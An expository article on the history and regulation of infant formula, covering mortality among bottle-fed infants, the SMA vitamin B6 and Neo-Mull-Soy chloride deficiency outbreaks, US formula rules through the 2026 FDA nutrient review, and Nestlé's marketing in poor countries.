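If the infants who got no breast milk had died at the same monthly rates as the breast-fed ones, 269 of them would have died. In fact 1,047 did, 3.9 times as many. The ratio was 7.7 for stomach and bowel diseases, which accounted for more than half of the extra deaths.

Poverty does not explain the difference, although death rates were much higher in poor families. The bottle-fed infants came from slightly better-off families on average, and correcting for fathers' earnings made the ratio a little larger. In Derby, too, hand-fed infants generally lived in better houses than breast-fed ones. *Breast Feeding*, a Children's Bureau booklet, cites overcrowded districts of London, New York and Chicago where infant mortality was fairly low because mothers customarily nursed.

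Doctors also often cited the siege of Paris in 1870–71. According to *Infant Feeding*, an 1885 article, general mortality doubled while infant mortality fell by 40 percent, because mothers had no choice but to breastfeed. The siege is weaker evidence than it seems, because it lasted from September to January and missed the summer, when diarrhoea killed the most infants.

A more serious problem is that frail infants were more likely to be bottle-fed. Some were too weak to suck, and some had mothers who were ill or dead. Of the infants without breast milk in the first month, 8.2 percent were premature and 5.5 percent were twins or triplets, compared with 3.1 and 1.6 percent of breastfed infants. Reid found the same tendency in Derbyshire, where twins and the infants of mothers in poor health were more often weaned early. When Woodbury corrected for prematurity, multiple births and mothers'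 deaths, the ratio fell from 3.9 to 3.27.

Some of this bias must remain in the corrected figure, because Woodbury could not correct for every kind of weakness. Bottle-fed infants died of malformations more than four times as often as expected. Bottle-feeding cannot cause a malformation, so either these infants had moved to the bottle because they were unwell, or bottle-feeding made an existing defect more dangerous.

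The timing of the deaths suggests that illness before weaning was not the main explanation. If mothers had mostly given bottles to babies who were already dying, deaths would have been most frequent in the month of the change. For infants who moved to the bottle in their second month, the death rate was 1.9 times that of breast-fed infants in that month and 6.3 times in the third. These figures cover only single, full-term infants whose mothers were alive. The infants had spent only part of their second month on the bottle, but even half a month at the third-month risk would have given a ratio of about 3, well above 1.9.

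The danger of bottle-feeding also varied with family income. During the first nine months, bottle-fed infants died 6.3 times as often as breast-fed ones in families where the father earned less than $550 a year, and 4.1 times as often where he earned $1,250 or more. Woodbury thought the better-off families probably used better foods or prepared them more carefully.

A second large American study is harder to use. In 1934 Grulee, Sanford and Herron reported on 20,061 infants who had attended welfare clinics in Chicago between 1924 and 1929. The appendix from National Academies Press gives their death rates per 1,000 as 1.5 for breast-fed infants, 6.9 for those on mixed feeding and 8.4 for those on the bottle. The last figure may be a percentage, which would make the rate 84 per 1,000, so no ratio calculated from it is reliable. The rate of 1.5 is also suspiciously low. It is about a third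 of the rate among breast-fed infants in Stockholm in the 1940s, even though the Stockholm figure leaves out the first month of life. The Chicago clinics may have missed infants who died before their first visit. The three groups rank in the same order as in Woodbury's results, but the numbers add little to them.

### What lowered the death rate?

Infant mortality in American cities fell steeply between 1900 and 1940, and historians have often given cleaner milk and water much of the credit. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, tested this with data from 25 cities that introduced controls in different years. Filtering the water supply reduced infant mortality by 11 to 12 percent. Neither limits on bacteria in milk nor testing cows for tuberculosis had a detectable effect. In a separate study of milk inspection between 1880 and 1910,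 Anderson and colleagues found only small, statistically insignificant effects on child deaths.

An influential earlier study by David Cutler and Grant Miller had credited filtration with a much larger share of the fall. When Anderson, Charles and Rees checked its data, they found that 79 of the 410 counts of infant deaths contained copying errors. Correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two thirds.

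These results are compatible with Woodbury's, because he compared infants on different foods, while the economists compared cities before and after a rule came in. Contaminated milk could have killed thousands of infants even if the rules did little to clean it up. Dairies might have ignored a rule, or already pasteurised their milk before they had to. Families could also spoil clean milk at home.

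A moderate benefit would also be hard to detect in a city's total infant deaths. In Woodbury's cities, stomach and bowel diseases among infants with no breast milk caused 495 of the 2,555 infant deaths, or 19 percent. A milk rule that prevented a quarter of those 495 deaths would have lowered infant mortality by only about 5 percent, less than half the effect of filtering water. If bottle-feeding had become as safe as breastfeeding, infant deaths in those cities would have fallen by no more than about 28 percent. This estimate uses Woodbury's corrected figures and counts only the infants with no breast milk.

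Figures from Berlin in the same appendix suggest that much of the improvement had other causes. Between 1885–86 and 1906, the sum of the monthly death rates from the second to the eleventh month fell by 66 percent among bottle-fed infants and 55 percent among breast-fed infants. Cleaner cow's milk can hardly have saved infants who drank none, so something else must have helped them, such as better housing, healthier mothers or less infection in the home. The bottle-fed infants presumably benefited from the same changes. Better milk may have contributed to their slightly larger fall, which also represents many more lives because so many more of them had been dying.

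Refrigeration may explain part of the fall in mortality that milk rules and water filters do not. In *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition*, an NBER summary of their research, economists report that water filtration reduced deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 15 percent in the cooler months but had little effect from June to September. The summer deaths therefore probably came from contaminated food or contact between people. Colder storage would have helped most in those months, but the economists had not yet tested this. They also suggest that better nutrition and living conditions played a part, which they call "an educated guess". Their main results start in 1900, when mortality was already falling, so they are less informative about the first controls.

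Summer diarrhoea had declined considerably in the United States by 1930, before most homes had an electric refrigerator, so if cold storage was responsible, it must have been mainly ice and chilled transport. By then, about six decades had passed since Liebig's food reached American shops, and four since patent foods became widely available there. For the first part of that time, nobody could have explained the danger properly. But Budin was distributing sterilised milk in 1892, so nearly four decades passed between a workable remedy and general safety.

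Once families had clean milk and clean bottles, the extra diarrhoea among bottle-fed infants could disappear. *The adequacy of artificial feeding in infancy*, a later study, found no significant difference in diarrhoea between breast-fed and properly bottle-fed infants, although the bottle-fed ones had more respiratory infections. In some cities, bottle-fed infants continued to die at higher rates for much longer. In Stockholm between 1943 and 1947, they died 1.75 times as often as breast-fed infants between the ages of one month and one year. In Belfast in 1941 and 1942, they died more than seven times as often between the ages of three and six months.

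## Two nutrient failures that led to the US formula law of 1980

By the 1930s, dirt and bacteria were no longer the main dangers of formula in the United States. But a clean formula that had kept infants healthy for years could still become dangerous if its manufacturer changed an ingredient. This happened to SMA in the early 1950s and to two soy formulas in 1978. Both manufacturers were trying to make their products healthier, and neither discovered before selling the new versions that some infants could no longer live on them alone.

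### Convulsions on liquid SMA

SMA had an unusually good record. According to a company history by SMA (2025), the formula's inventor, Dr Gerstenberger, replaced the butterfat of cow's milk with fats closer to those of human milk, and had completed trials with more than 300 babies by 1918. Some time before January 1952, the manufacturer replaced the formula's coconut oil with palm oil. This was an improvement by one measure, since infants on the new version had stools and gut bacteria more like those of breastfed infants.

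In December 1952 a nurse in Arkansas wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of food and medicines. Her three-month-old, fed liquid SMA formula since birth, had been having convulsions, which stopped when the paediatrician switched the baby to evaporated milk and corn syrup. She had since heard of eight similar cases nearby. Nelson, the FDA's chief nutritionist, later described the investigation in *Association of Vitamin B6 Deficiency With Convulsions in Infants*. The manufacturer already knew of 12 cases, most of them in Arkansas and northern Texas. It blamed the water that parents mixed with the formula, because a severe drought there had changed the water's mineral content.

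By the end of February 1953 FDA inspectors had collected records of more than 50 cases. The infants were irritable and very sensitive to noise, and they had diarrhoea and vomiting, followed by seizures that could recur 11 times a day. All of them had been drinking the new liquid. There were no cases among infants on the powder, which had the same basic recipe, and every sick infant improved on a different food. Blood and urine tests found nothing useful, and the formula was sterile and chemically unremarkable.

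In March an FDA scientist, O. L. Kline, recognised the symptoms. Kline had worked on an experiment, published in 1942, in which young rats had seizures because their mothers' diet lacked vitamin B6. The rats recovered quickly on an adequate diet, as the infants did on another formula, whereas poisoned patients usually take longer to recover.

The manufacturer had used less milk in SMA to bring its protein down to the level in human milk, which also reduced the vitamins from the milk. It added several of them back, but not B6. It then sterilised the liquid with heat, which makes the forms of B6 found in food react with amino acids and sugars to produce a compound that the body cannot fully use. The powder did not go through this sterilisation step.

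Heat explains why the liquid was dangerous and the powder was not, but not why the convulsions began only after the change of oil. Nelson suggested that palm oil might have altered the gut bacteria so that they made less B6 or consumed more of it, or that infants might need more B6 with a different fat. These were reasonable guesses, but Nelson had no direct evidence from infants.

The shortage of B6 itself was much better established. In May 1953 Charles May of the University of Iowa injected a convulsing infant with pyridoxine, a form of B6, and kept the infant on liquid SMA. The convulsions stopped, and other doctors soon reported the same result. Because the infant was still on SMA, a change of formula could not explain the recovery.

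MedLink, a medical reference work, credits the discovery to David Coursin, a paediatrician in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Nelson complained that several published reports, including Coursin's, omitted the FDA's role. The agency's account may also be somewhat partial, but without its inspectors it would have been hard to see that scattered cases in Arkansas, Texas and Pennsylvania had the same cause.

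Nobody knows how many infants fell ill. MedLink gives 54. Nelson says there were more than a hundred cases before doctors recognised the deficiency, but this is a minimum because it includes only the cases that reached the agency. Porter (1984), in *Infant Formula*, a briefing for the US Congress, puts the number at about 2,000 without explaining where the figure comes from, and mentions reports of permanent brain damage in some of the infants.

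The recall removed more than a million cans from sale, starting on 15 May. The manufacturer added pyridoxine and went back to the old fats, but a few infants fell ill as late as September, probably because old cans were still in use. Most cases were in rural areas. Nelson thought that city paediatricians had protected many infants by recommending solid food and vitamin drops early, so the defect showed mainly in infants who depended entirely on the formula.

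Unlike the makers of patent foods that caused scurvy, SMA's manufacturer was dealing with a known vitamin. Chemists had isolated B6 in 1938 and synthesised it a year later. It was hard to measure in SMA because the standard chemical method did not work on milk products, and rats could not thrive on a food with so little protein and so much lactose. But the manufacturer could have added B6 as a precaution, as it did with other B vitamins, or followed a group of infants fed only the new liquid for several months.

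### The missing chloride

Syntex, a Californian company, had sold its soy formulas Neo-Mull-Soy and Cho-Free for about a decade. Parents used such formulas for infants who could not tolerate cow's milk. In 1974 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended less salt in infant foods, to reduce the risk of high blood pressure. Syntex stopped adding salt to both formulas in March 1978. Salt is sodium chloride, so this also removed most of the chloride. In June the company switched to a different soy protein, which may have reduced the chloride further. At about the same time it stopped routinely testing its formulas for chloride.

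The Academy had recommended in 1976 that formula contain at least 11 milliequivalents of chloride per litre, but no federal rule set a minimum. The deficient formulas had about 2 to 4 milliequivalents per litre.

The kidneys remove surplus bicarbonate, which is alkaline, from the blood partly by exchanging it for chloride. Without enough chloride, bicarbonate builds up and the blood becomes too alkaline, a condition called metabolic alkalosis. The infants also lost potassium, which weakened their muscles. They stopped eating well, became constipated and lethargic, and failed to gain weight.

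The harm developed slowly. *The dietary chloride deficiency syndrome* (1980) describes 12 affected infants, ten of whom had been on Neo-Mull-Soy for three to five months before doctors investigated. All 12 had fallen well behind in weight for their age. Head growth had also slowed in five of the six infants whose heads had been measured before.

Doctors could easily mistake the illness for Bartter syndrome, a rare disorder in which the kidneys lose potassium. *Neo-Mull-Soy Metabolic Alkalosis* describes an eight-month-old whose doctors made this diagnosis and prescribed potassium chloride, aspirin and another anti-inflammatory drug. A urine test could have shown that the diagnosis was wrong, because the child was excreting very little chloride.

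A doctor in Memphis noticed that three infants with apparent Bartter syndrome recovered quickly on small doses of potassium chloride, although patients with the real disease need large doses for life. All three were drinking Neo-Mull-Soy. The federal disease-control agency, CDC, learned of the doctor's suspicion on 26 July 1979. According to *Infant Metabolic Alkalosis and Soy-Based Formula*, CDC's report on the outbreak with a commentary added in 1996, the agency surveyed pediatric kidney specialists around the country on 30 July. It asked about any infant with unexplained alkalosis and poor growth or appetite, because asking only about confirmed Bartter syndrome might have missed the outbreak.

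The agency soon had 31 cases besides the first three, and knew what 27 of those infants had eaten. Of the 27, 26 were on Neo-Mull-Soy, which had only 10 to 12 percent of the soy formula market. If the brand had been irrelevant, about three of the 27 would have been on it, even if all 27 were on soy formula. The committee that surveyed infantile scurvy in the 1890s had no such comparison. Even stronger evidence came from some infants who recovered, went back to the formula without being given extra chloride, and fell ill again.

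Syntex tested several batches before meeting investigators on 1 August, and none had enough chloride. It stopped production and announced a recall the next day, a week after the CDC first heard of the problem. By then the formula had been short of chloride for about 16 months. Syntex had earlier dropped the chloride test it ran in those few days, and that test would have revealed the fault before the first can was sold.

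Porter estimates that about 20,000 children were using the two formulas at the time of the recall. The CDC had registered 115 cases by the end of August and eventually 141, or about 0.7 percent of those children, though milder cases probably went unnoticed. None of the 31 infants in its first report died. Syntex's sales staff made 26,000 visits to customers, and the company destroyed more than 2 million cans. Some cans stayed on the shelves for a time, partly because an FDA office misread its instructions for checking the recall. A charity asked for the recalled formula for its overseas food programme, but the FDA refused because it considered the formula no more fit for infants abroad than for American ones.

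Infants who became ill on the chloride-deficient soy formula had good alternatives. Other soy formulas contained enough chloride, and infants who switched to them did not relapse. Infants who became ill on SMA also had a good alternative, since they recovered on evaporated milk. So in each case, nearly all the harm came from a defect in one product.

### How the children developed

Treated infants recovered quickly, but doctors did not know whether months of deficiency had affected their brains. In *Developmental outcome in children exposed to chloride-deficient formula*, Willoughby, Moss and colleagues found that children who had relied more exclusively on the deficient formula scored lower on mental development at age two. The correlation of −0.55 was strong, but its significance level implies that it came from only about 20 children. The researchers found a similar relationship at age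 four.

Malloy, Graubard and colleagues later examined 35 of the 141 registered children at ages nine and ten, in *Hypochloremic Metabolic Alkalosis from Ingestion of a Chloride-Deficient Infant Formula* (1991). The comparison groups were 32 children who had used the chloride-deficient formulas without a reported illness and 61 who had used other soy formulas. The children who had been ill had caught up in growth, and their intelligence was normal. They averaged 10.5 on an arithmetic test, compared with 12.0 for the children who had used other soy formulas. On a coding test, which involves copying symbols at speed, the averages were 9.0 and 10.8.

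The average for all children on these tests is 10, so the children who had been ill were close to normal and the comparison group was above it. The clearest warning was that the children who had been ill were about three times as likely as children in general to score below the normal range for expressing themselves in words. But the groups' average language scores did not differ significantly, and with so many tests some differences would arise by chance. Only a quarter of the registered children took part, and those with problems may have been more likely to come forward. The study rules out severe lasting damage in most of these children, but a small effect on language remains possible.

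### The act of 1980 and the rules of 2014

Before 1980, federal rules set minimum amounts for protein, fat and some vitamins and minerals, but a manufacturer could sell a formula with less if the label told parents to supplement the diet. The Syntex case led Congress to pass the Infant Formula Act in September 1980. The act set minimum levels for a list of nutrients, now including chloride, and maximum levels for some, and made it illegal to sell a formula outside these limits. Manufacturers had to notify the government before producing a new formula or changing an old one, report any deficiency that might endanger infants, and keep distribution records so that they could recall a faulty batch.

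The FDA took until April 1982 to finish its quality control rules, and in the meantime SMA was short of vitamin B6 again. An employee at its manufacturer, Wyeth, had put a canister of vitamin B1 into a container labelled B6. Wyeth tested every batch, but only after shipping it, so the faulty formula reached the shops. In March 1982 it recalled nearly 3 million cans of SMA and Nursoy, its soy formula. Two years later, Porter knew of no resulting illness. The new rules required manufacturers to wait for laboratory results on certain nutrients before shipping.

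Consumer groups sued the FDA in December 1982, arguing that the rules were too weak to carry out the act. In 1986 Congress amended the act to require manufacturers to test each batch for every listed nutrient before distributing it. The amendments also called for rules on good manufacturing practice and on "quality factors", which concern whether infants can use the nutrients and grow. The FDA proposed these rules in 1996 and completed them in 2014.

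A case in Israel shows what can happen when nobody notices that a finished formula lacks a nutrient. In late 2003, several infants went into intensive care with brain disease, and two died of heart failure. *Outbreak of Life-Threatening Thiamine Deficiency in Infants in Israel* reports that all had been fed the same soy formula, which contained no detectable thiamine, or vitamin B1. The German manufacturer said an employee had left the vitamin out because soybeans naturally contain it, but had not accounted for heating, which destroyed it.

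Manufacturers must now register a new formula with the FDA and describe it at least 90 days before selling it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulation of Infant Formula*. The FDA can object, but it does not formally approve formulas. An existing formula counts as new after a major change. eCFR's *Infant Formula Requirements Pertaining to Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Quality Control Procedures* (2014), the official text of the rules, defines a major change partly as one where "experience or theory would predict" a possible significant harm to nutrient levels or to how well the body absorbs nutrients. Examples include using a new factory, adopting a new sterilising technology and switching to an unfamiliar fat.

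SMA's change to palm oil would probably count as major under this definition. Removing the salt from Neo-Mull-Soy should count too, because salt contains chloride and the loss was predictable. But the manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change is major, and Syntex had overlooked the problem. The batch test is more dependable because it would have detected the missing chloride even if nobody had thought about it.

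Protein needs a separate test because a formula can contain enough of it in a form that infants can't use well. Manufacturers feed the protein to young rats and calculate how much weight the animals gain for each gram of it they eat. PolicyRisk's *FDA Uses Rats to Prove Your Baby Formula Works* (2026) summarises the guidance on these studies that the FDA issued in May 2026. The FDA recommends keeping the composition of the test and reference diets within 20 percent of each other, and it expects to discuss replacements for the rat test.

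### What a growth study can detect

A manufacturer must also run a study to show that infants grow normally on a new formula. The study lasts at least 15 weeks and enrols infants no more than two weeks old, according to eCFR's *Requirements for quality factors for infant formulas*. Researchers record how much formula the infants drink and measure their weight, length and head size at least six times. They usually assign infants at random to the new formula or to one already on sale. Infants double their weight in a few months, so the effects of a poor formula can appear quickly. The study ends at about the age when many infants start other foods, which could hide a deficiency in the formula.

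A committee of paediatricians advised the FDA in 1988 to look for a difference of 3 grams a day in weight gain, or 315 grams over 15 weeks. If gains typically vary between infants by 6 grams a day (one standard deviation), a study needs about 60 infants on each formula to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

Such a study would probably have found the fault in Neo-Mull-Soy. Counting only visibly ill infants might not have been enough, because at the reported rate of 0.7 percent, a group of 60 would include a case only about a third of the time. But infants in a study have no other food, so their risk would have been higher, and weighing them would have revealed slow growth before anyone diagnosed alkalosis. It is harder to tell whether a study would have found the fault in SMA, because nobody knows what share of infants on the liquid had convulsions or whether the rest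 grew normally.

The same study would have missed scurvy, because it ends when infants are about four months old, before the disease usually appeared.

A trial also could not detect effects on learning in time. The gap of 1.5 points in arithmetic between children in the Malloy study is half a standard deviation, as is the gap of 3 grams a day in the example above, so sixty children in each group would be enough to detect it. But researchers would have to follow them for most of a decade, until they were old enough to do arithmetic, while other infants went on drinking the formula.

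The Institute of Medicine's *Infant Formula* (2004), a report that the FDA and the Canadian health ministry requested, recommended monitoring infants for as long as formula is a substantial part of their diet. It described normal growth as a minimal test, because an infant can grow well while the brain or another organ develops badly. It also recommended a comparison group fed on human milk, to guard against a gradual decline in which each new formula is slightly worse than the last but close enough to pass.

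The report also pointed out that a small study may find no significant difference between two groups simply because it has too few infants. Standard significance tests look for a difference, but a manufacturer wants to show that there is none that matters. It is better to decide in advance how large a shortfall would be acceptable and then show that the real one is smaller. But the Institute of Medicine noted that scientists had little evidence for choosing that limit, and it found no specific evidence for the figure of 3 grams a day.

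The FDA's rules call for an "adequate and well-controlled" study but define neither term. The agency announced in 2003 that it would issue guidance but had published none by November 2024, according to the National Academies' *Protein Quality and Growth Monitoring Studies* (2025). Canadian and European regulators do describe what they expect. According to the eCFR, formulas that were already legal when the US rule took effect did not have to undergo the new study, and a manufacturer that changes an existing formula can ask for an exemption if it explains why the change does not call for a study.

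### Suitable by what standard?

Kent (2019), in *Comparing Breastfeeding and Feeding with Infant Formula*, argues that regulators should check the results of feeding infants formula, compared with breastfeeding, instead of checking its ingredients. International guidelines require the ingredients to have been "proved to be suitable for infant feeding", but have never defined what would count as proof. Kent would require evidence of how well a formula protects infants from infection and supports their eyesight, immunity and mental development. Kent put a version of this argument to the FDA in 2014 and received no reply.

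The FDA had come close to agreeing in 1996, when it proposed a broad definition of healthy growth that included the development of the brain, movement and the immune system. The rules it eventually adopted require tests of only physical growth and protein quality.

Kent is right that passing these tests does not make a formula equal to breastfeeding. But, as Kent acknowledges, researchers cannot ethically assign infants to breastfeeding or formula at random, so comparisons of long-term health remain subject to confounding. Randomised trials can test whether a formula is at least as good as the others on sale, which is the useful comparison for an infant who cannot have human milk. These trials could measure much more than weight.

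The Institute of Medicine made a narrower criticism, that the existing rules had worked well for conventional ingredients such as vitamins and minerals but were not sufficient for new ones, such as live bacteria and the fatty acids that manufacturers add to imitate human milk. Chemists can measure chloride in every batch and compare the result with a known requirement, but a newly added bacterium may have no known requirement, and it could have an unwanted effect on the immune system that appears years later.

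Most new ingredients enter formula through the "generally recognised as safe" procedure. The manufacturer decides that qualified experts agree an ingredient is safe, then notifies the FDA, which may reply that it has no questions. Food Safety Magazine reports that a company with a complete safety file can sell a new ingredient without notifying the agency. In 2026 the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory. The Institute of Medicine had wanted further safeguards, including a paediatrician on the expert panel, tests in at least two kinds of animal and planned monitoring after sale. At the time of its report, monitoring mostly depended on a parent or doctor suspecting the formula and complaining. Doctors did so for convulsions and severe alkalosis, but few people would connect a child's difficulties at school with a formula from years before.

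### The review that began in 2025

The nutrient limits also need revising as knowledge improves. FDA's *Operation Stork Speed* describes a programme the US government started in March 2025 to improve the safety and supply of formula. The programme includes the first full review of the required nutrients since 1998.

The FDA published its first proposal on 2 November 2026. It had reviewed eight of the 30 required nutrients and proposed new limits for four of them. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Proposes Significant Changes to Infant Formula Nutrient Requirements* (2026) lists the amounts, in micrograms per 100 kilocalories of formula.

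| Nutrient | Current limits | Proposed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Iodine | 5–75 | 15–50 |
| Vitamin A | 75–225 | 70–120 |
| Vitamin D | 1–2.5 | 2–3 |
| Manganese | At least 5, no maximum | 1–50 |

The limits for chloride, sodium, potassium and selenium would stay the same. The higher minimum for iodine is meant to support the thyroid and the developing brain. A formula with only a third of that amount can currently pass its batch tests, so the usefulness of those tests depends on how well the limits are set. The maximum for manganese addresses concern that too much may harm the brain. Soy formulas naturally contain more manganese and could have difficulty meeting this limit, and the FDA has asked manufacturers whether they can.

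ABC News' *FDA proposes rule updating nutrient requirements for infant formula* (2026) reports that the agency is also asking whether to require some ingredients that manufacturers now add voluntarily. Comments on the proposal close on 2 March 2027. The FDA plans two more proposals for the remaining nutrients before it issues a single final rule. Manufacturers would then have about three years to comply, so the change would come in 2030 at the earliest.

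## Formula in poor countries

Parents mix powdered formula with water, which makes up most of the feed. In the rich countries of the 1960s, most parents had clean tap water, a stove and a refrigerator, so a powder with the right nutrients was reasonably safe. But birth rates there were falling, and formula companies looked for new customers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where many families had none of these things.

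### How a sound powder became dangerous

Families who drew water from a river or an open well often mixed formula with water that carried bacteria and parasites. Boiling would have killed them, but a young infant feeds six or more times a day, and boiling water for each feed takes a lot of firewood or paraffin. A mother could save fuel by boiling a day's supply at once, but water stored in an open container might pick up new germs.

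Formula was also very expensive for poor families. ENN's *Effect of Breastfeeding and Formula Feeding on Transmission of HIV-1*, a summary for aid workers of a Kenyan trial, puts the cost at about $300 for six months, when average income in Kenya was around $400 a year. Families could save money by adding more water. An infant who needs 500 kilocalories a day gets them from about three quarters of a litre of full-strength formula. At half strength, the infant would need a litre and a half, which is too much for a small baby to drink, so it would slowly starve even with a full stomach. Diarrhoea is more dangerous to a malnourished infant and makes the malnutrition worse.

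Printed instructions were no help to parents who couldn't read them. Manufacturers could have added pictures or used a local language, but parents would still have needed clean water and cheap fuel to prepare formula safely.

None of this should have surprised the companies, after the summer diarrhoea that had killed so many bottle-fed infants in Europe and America.

### Why mothers could not easily go back

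As in the American shortage of 2022, a mother whose milk had dwindled could not easily return to breastfeeding, even if formula was making her baby ill. Suckling releases the hormone prolactin, which stimulates milk production, while milk left in the breast slows it. A baby full of formula suckles less, so the mother makes less milk and the baby needs more formula. Some women can restart their supply by putting the baby to the breast many times a day for days or weeks, but a hungry baby may refuse a breast that gives almost nothing.

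The first days after birth matter most for breastfeeding, because the mother's milk supply is not yet established. Critics accused Nestlé of giving maternity hospitals free or cheap formula, often through "milk nurses", saleswomen in nurses' uniforms. *Mortality from Nestlé's Marketing of Infant Formula in Low and Middle-Income Countries* (Anttila-Hughes, Fernald and colleagues, 2018) quotes the company's annual report for 1969, which welcomed the growing number of births in maternity hospitals, "where it is easier to reach mothers". A mother could start her baby on formula in a ward with clean water and trained staff, then go home a few days later to a house with neither. By then she had little milk, and the family had to buy more formula.

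In Chile, the share of children who were breastfed reportedly fell from 90 percent in 1960 to 10 percent in 1968, after formula arrived. Formula doesn't explain the whole decline, because cities were also growing and women's work was changing in many of the countries where formula was introduced.

### The campaign and the companies' defence

The first well-known protest came in 1939, when Cicely Williams, a Jamaican-born doctor working in Singapore, gave a talk called "Milk and Murder". She attacked the promotion of sweetened condensed milk for infants and said deaths from such misguided propaganda should count as murder. In 1972 the nutritionist Derrick Jelliffe coined the phrase "commerciogenic malnutrition" for malnutrition that companies had helped to cause. Two years later the British charity War on Want published *The Baby Killer*, a pamphlet by the journalist Mike Muller about how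 companies sold powdered milk in poor countries. A Swiss group translated it under a title that accused Nestlé of killing babies. Nestlé sued for libel and won, on the grounds that it was not criminally responsible for the deaths.

American activists began a boycott of Nestlé in July 1977. At Senate hearings the following May, Edward Kennedy asked a Nestlé executive whether the company was responsible when mothers mixed its formula with unclean water, and the executive said it was not. In 1981 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted an international code on marketing by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against. The code rules out advertising formula to the public and giving mothers free samples. It is voluntary unless a country turns it into law.

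Nestlé agreed to follow the code in 1984, and the activists suspended their boycott. They resumed it in 1988 after finding that hospitals were still getting free and cheap formula, and it continues today. In 2019 Nestlé itself reported 107 breaches of the code in its operations.

The company has always denied that its marketing was unethical. Its defenders argued that some mothers could not breastfeed or had to work, and that their infants would otherwise have had something worse, such as rice water or diluted condensed milk. They blamed the deaths on poverty and bad water, which no food company had caused. This is a good defence of selling formula, because an infant who already has no breast milk needs some substitute, as the babies of Lancashire mill-workers did. But it is a weak reason for promoting formula in maternity wards, where nearly every mother had just become able to breastfeed.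 The company could also find out what water its customers had before it entered a market, so the argument about water counts against it.

### How many infants died?

Early estimates of the deaths varied widely. Jelliffe told the Senate that formula caused 10 million infant deaths a year. Stephen Joseph, an official of the American aid agency, and James Grant, the head of UNICEF, each put the figure at about a million. Jelliffe's number is hard to believe. Anttila-Hughes and colleagues count about 54 million infants born in 1981 in the poorer countries where Nestlé sold formula, so 10 million deaths would have been almost one in five.

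The economists tried to measure the effect of Nestlé's arrival directly. They dated its entry into each country to the first year in which its reports to investors listed the product category that includes formula as sold there. They matched these dates to household surveys in which women listed all their children, including any who had died. The paper's January 2025 revision covers 2.6 million births in 38 countries, 18 that Nestlé entered and 20 controls.

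They then compared siblings born before and after Nestlé arrived, so nothing about the mother that stayed the same could explain a difference in the children's risk of death. The economists subtracted the corresponding difference between siblings in the control countries over the same years, to remove changes that affected infants everywhere. They estimated the effect separately for households with clean water, such as piped water or a protected well, and for those using open wells, rivers or water from a tanker.

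| Time since Nestlé's entry | Extra infant deaths per 1,000 births, clean water | Extra infant deaths per 1,000 births, unclean water |
|---|---|---|
| Year of entry | −7.8 | 6.0 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 12.4 |
| 2 years | 10.1 | 14.8 |
| 3 years | 10.0 | 37.7 |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 25.7 |
| 5 years | 11.0 | 33.5 |
| Average effect | 3.6 | 19.4 |

The average effect in households with unclean water equals 27 percent of their infant mortality. Applied to every country where Nestlé sold formula, this implies about 212,000 deaths in 1981, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 114,000 to 310,000. The economists estimated 10.9 million deaths from 1960 to 2015. They found no statistically significant average effect in households with clean water, and concluded that contaminated formula caused the deaths and that the loss of breast milk itself made little difference to mortality.

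The yearly figures don't fully support that conclusion. In households with clean water, deaths were about 10 per 1,000 higher in three of the five years after entry, and each increase was statistically significant. Losing breast milk may have killed some of these infants too, or something else may have gone wrong in the same countries at the same time. If something else went wrong, the clean-water households are a better control group than the other countries, and subtracting their average increase leaves an effect of about 16 per 1,000, or roughly 170,000 deaths in 1981.

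A more serious doubt is whether enough infants switched to formula to produce so many deaths. The surveys have no feeding records from before Nestlé's entry, so the economists compared countries with and without Nestlé, using UNICEF data from 1998 onwards. Where Nestlé was present, the share of infants under six months who drank formula or other milk was only 7 to 10 percentage points higher. If entry changed the feeding of 10 infants in 100 and killed about 2 of them, one in five of those who switched died because of it. None of the studies of HIV and infant feeding described below found a toll that high. The calculation is rough, because the UNICEF data record only what infants drank at one moment, and more of them must have had formula at some time. Families with unclean water may also have differed from the national average.

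The economists checked their result by calculating an expected effect, and got 15 to 28 deaths per 1,000, which fits. But they assumed that 63 percent of infants used formula. In the UNICEF data, only about a quarter to a third of infants under six months had formula or any other milk, even in countries where Nestlé operated. With 30 percent in place of 63, the same calculation gives 7 to 13 deaths per 1,000.

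The estimate has also changed a great deal between versions. In 2018 Anttila-Hughes and colleagues reported 9.4 extra deaths per 1,000 births and about 66,000 deaths in 1981. Their comparison of siblings gave a net effect of only about 5 per 1,000. That version counted only surface water, such as rivers and ponds, as unclean. The revision added wells and tankers, which are usually somewhat safer, so the average effect should have fallen, but it doubled. The revision also uses a different set of countries and a newer statistical method, and the result evidently depends heavily on such choices.

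The dates of entry are also uncertain. Nestlé's reports grouped formula with other milk products from 1993 and with ice cream from 1995, and seven of the 18 countries have entry dates from those years. But wrong dates would usually hide an effect rather than create one. The study also leaves out deaths due to other companies' formula. It is reasonable to believe that Nestlé's expansion killed many infants in homes with unsafe water, and that the number in a peak year was between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand.

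The marketing code did not obviously solve the problem. In countries that Nestlé entered after agreeing to it in 1984, infant mortality in households with unclean water still rose by 12.4 per 1,000. This increase is smaller than the main estimate, but the difference could be due to chance. Restricting advertising does not make water clean, and the economists suggest selling formula already mixed or packing chlorine tablets with it.

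### HIV and the risk of breast milk

Recommending breastfeeding became harder in the 1980s, when doctors realised that a mother with HIV could infect her baby through her milk. Without treatment, about half of infected infants died before the age of two. Formula removed the risk of infection through milk but brought back the danger of diarrhoea, and nobody knew which danger was greater.

Unusually, researchers could assign the infants of women with HIV to breast or bottle at random, because each had a serious risk. Ruth Nduati and colleagues ran the first such trial in Nairobi between 1992 and 1998, and reported it in *Effect of breastfeeding and formula feeding on transmission of HIV-1* (2000). They enrolled 425 women with HIV, none of whom had taken antiretroviral drugs. After two years, 36.7 percent of the infants in the breastfeeding group had HIV, compared with 20.5 percent in the formula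 group. Many of the infected infants in the formula group had caught it before or during birth. Mortality was similar, at 24.4 percent with breastfeeding and 20.0 percent with formula. Seventy percent of the formula group were alive and free of HIV, compared with 58 percent of the breastfeeding group.

Formula was therefore the better choice for these infants. The trial probably understates formula's effect on infection, because only 70 percent of the mothers in the formula group kept to formula. But ENN warned that formula might not be the better choice where families had less access to clean water or knew less about preparing feeds.

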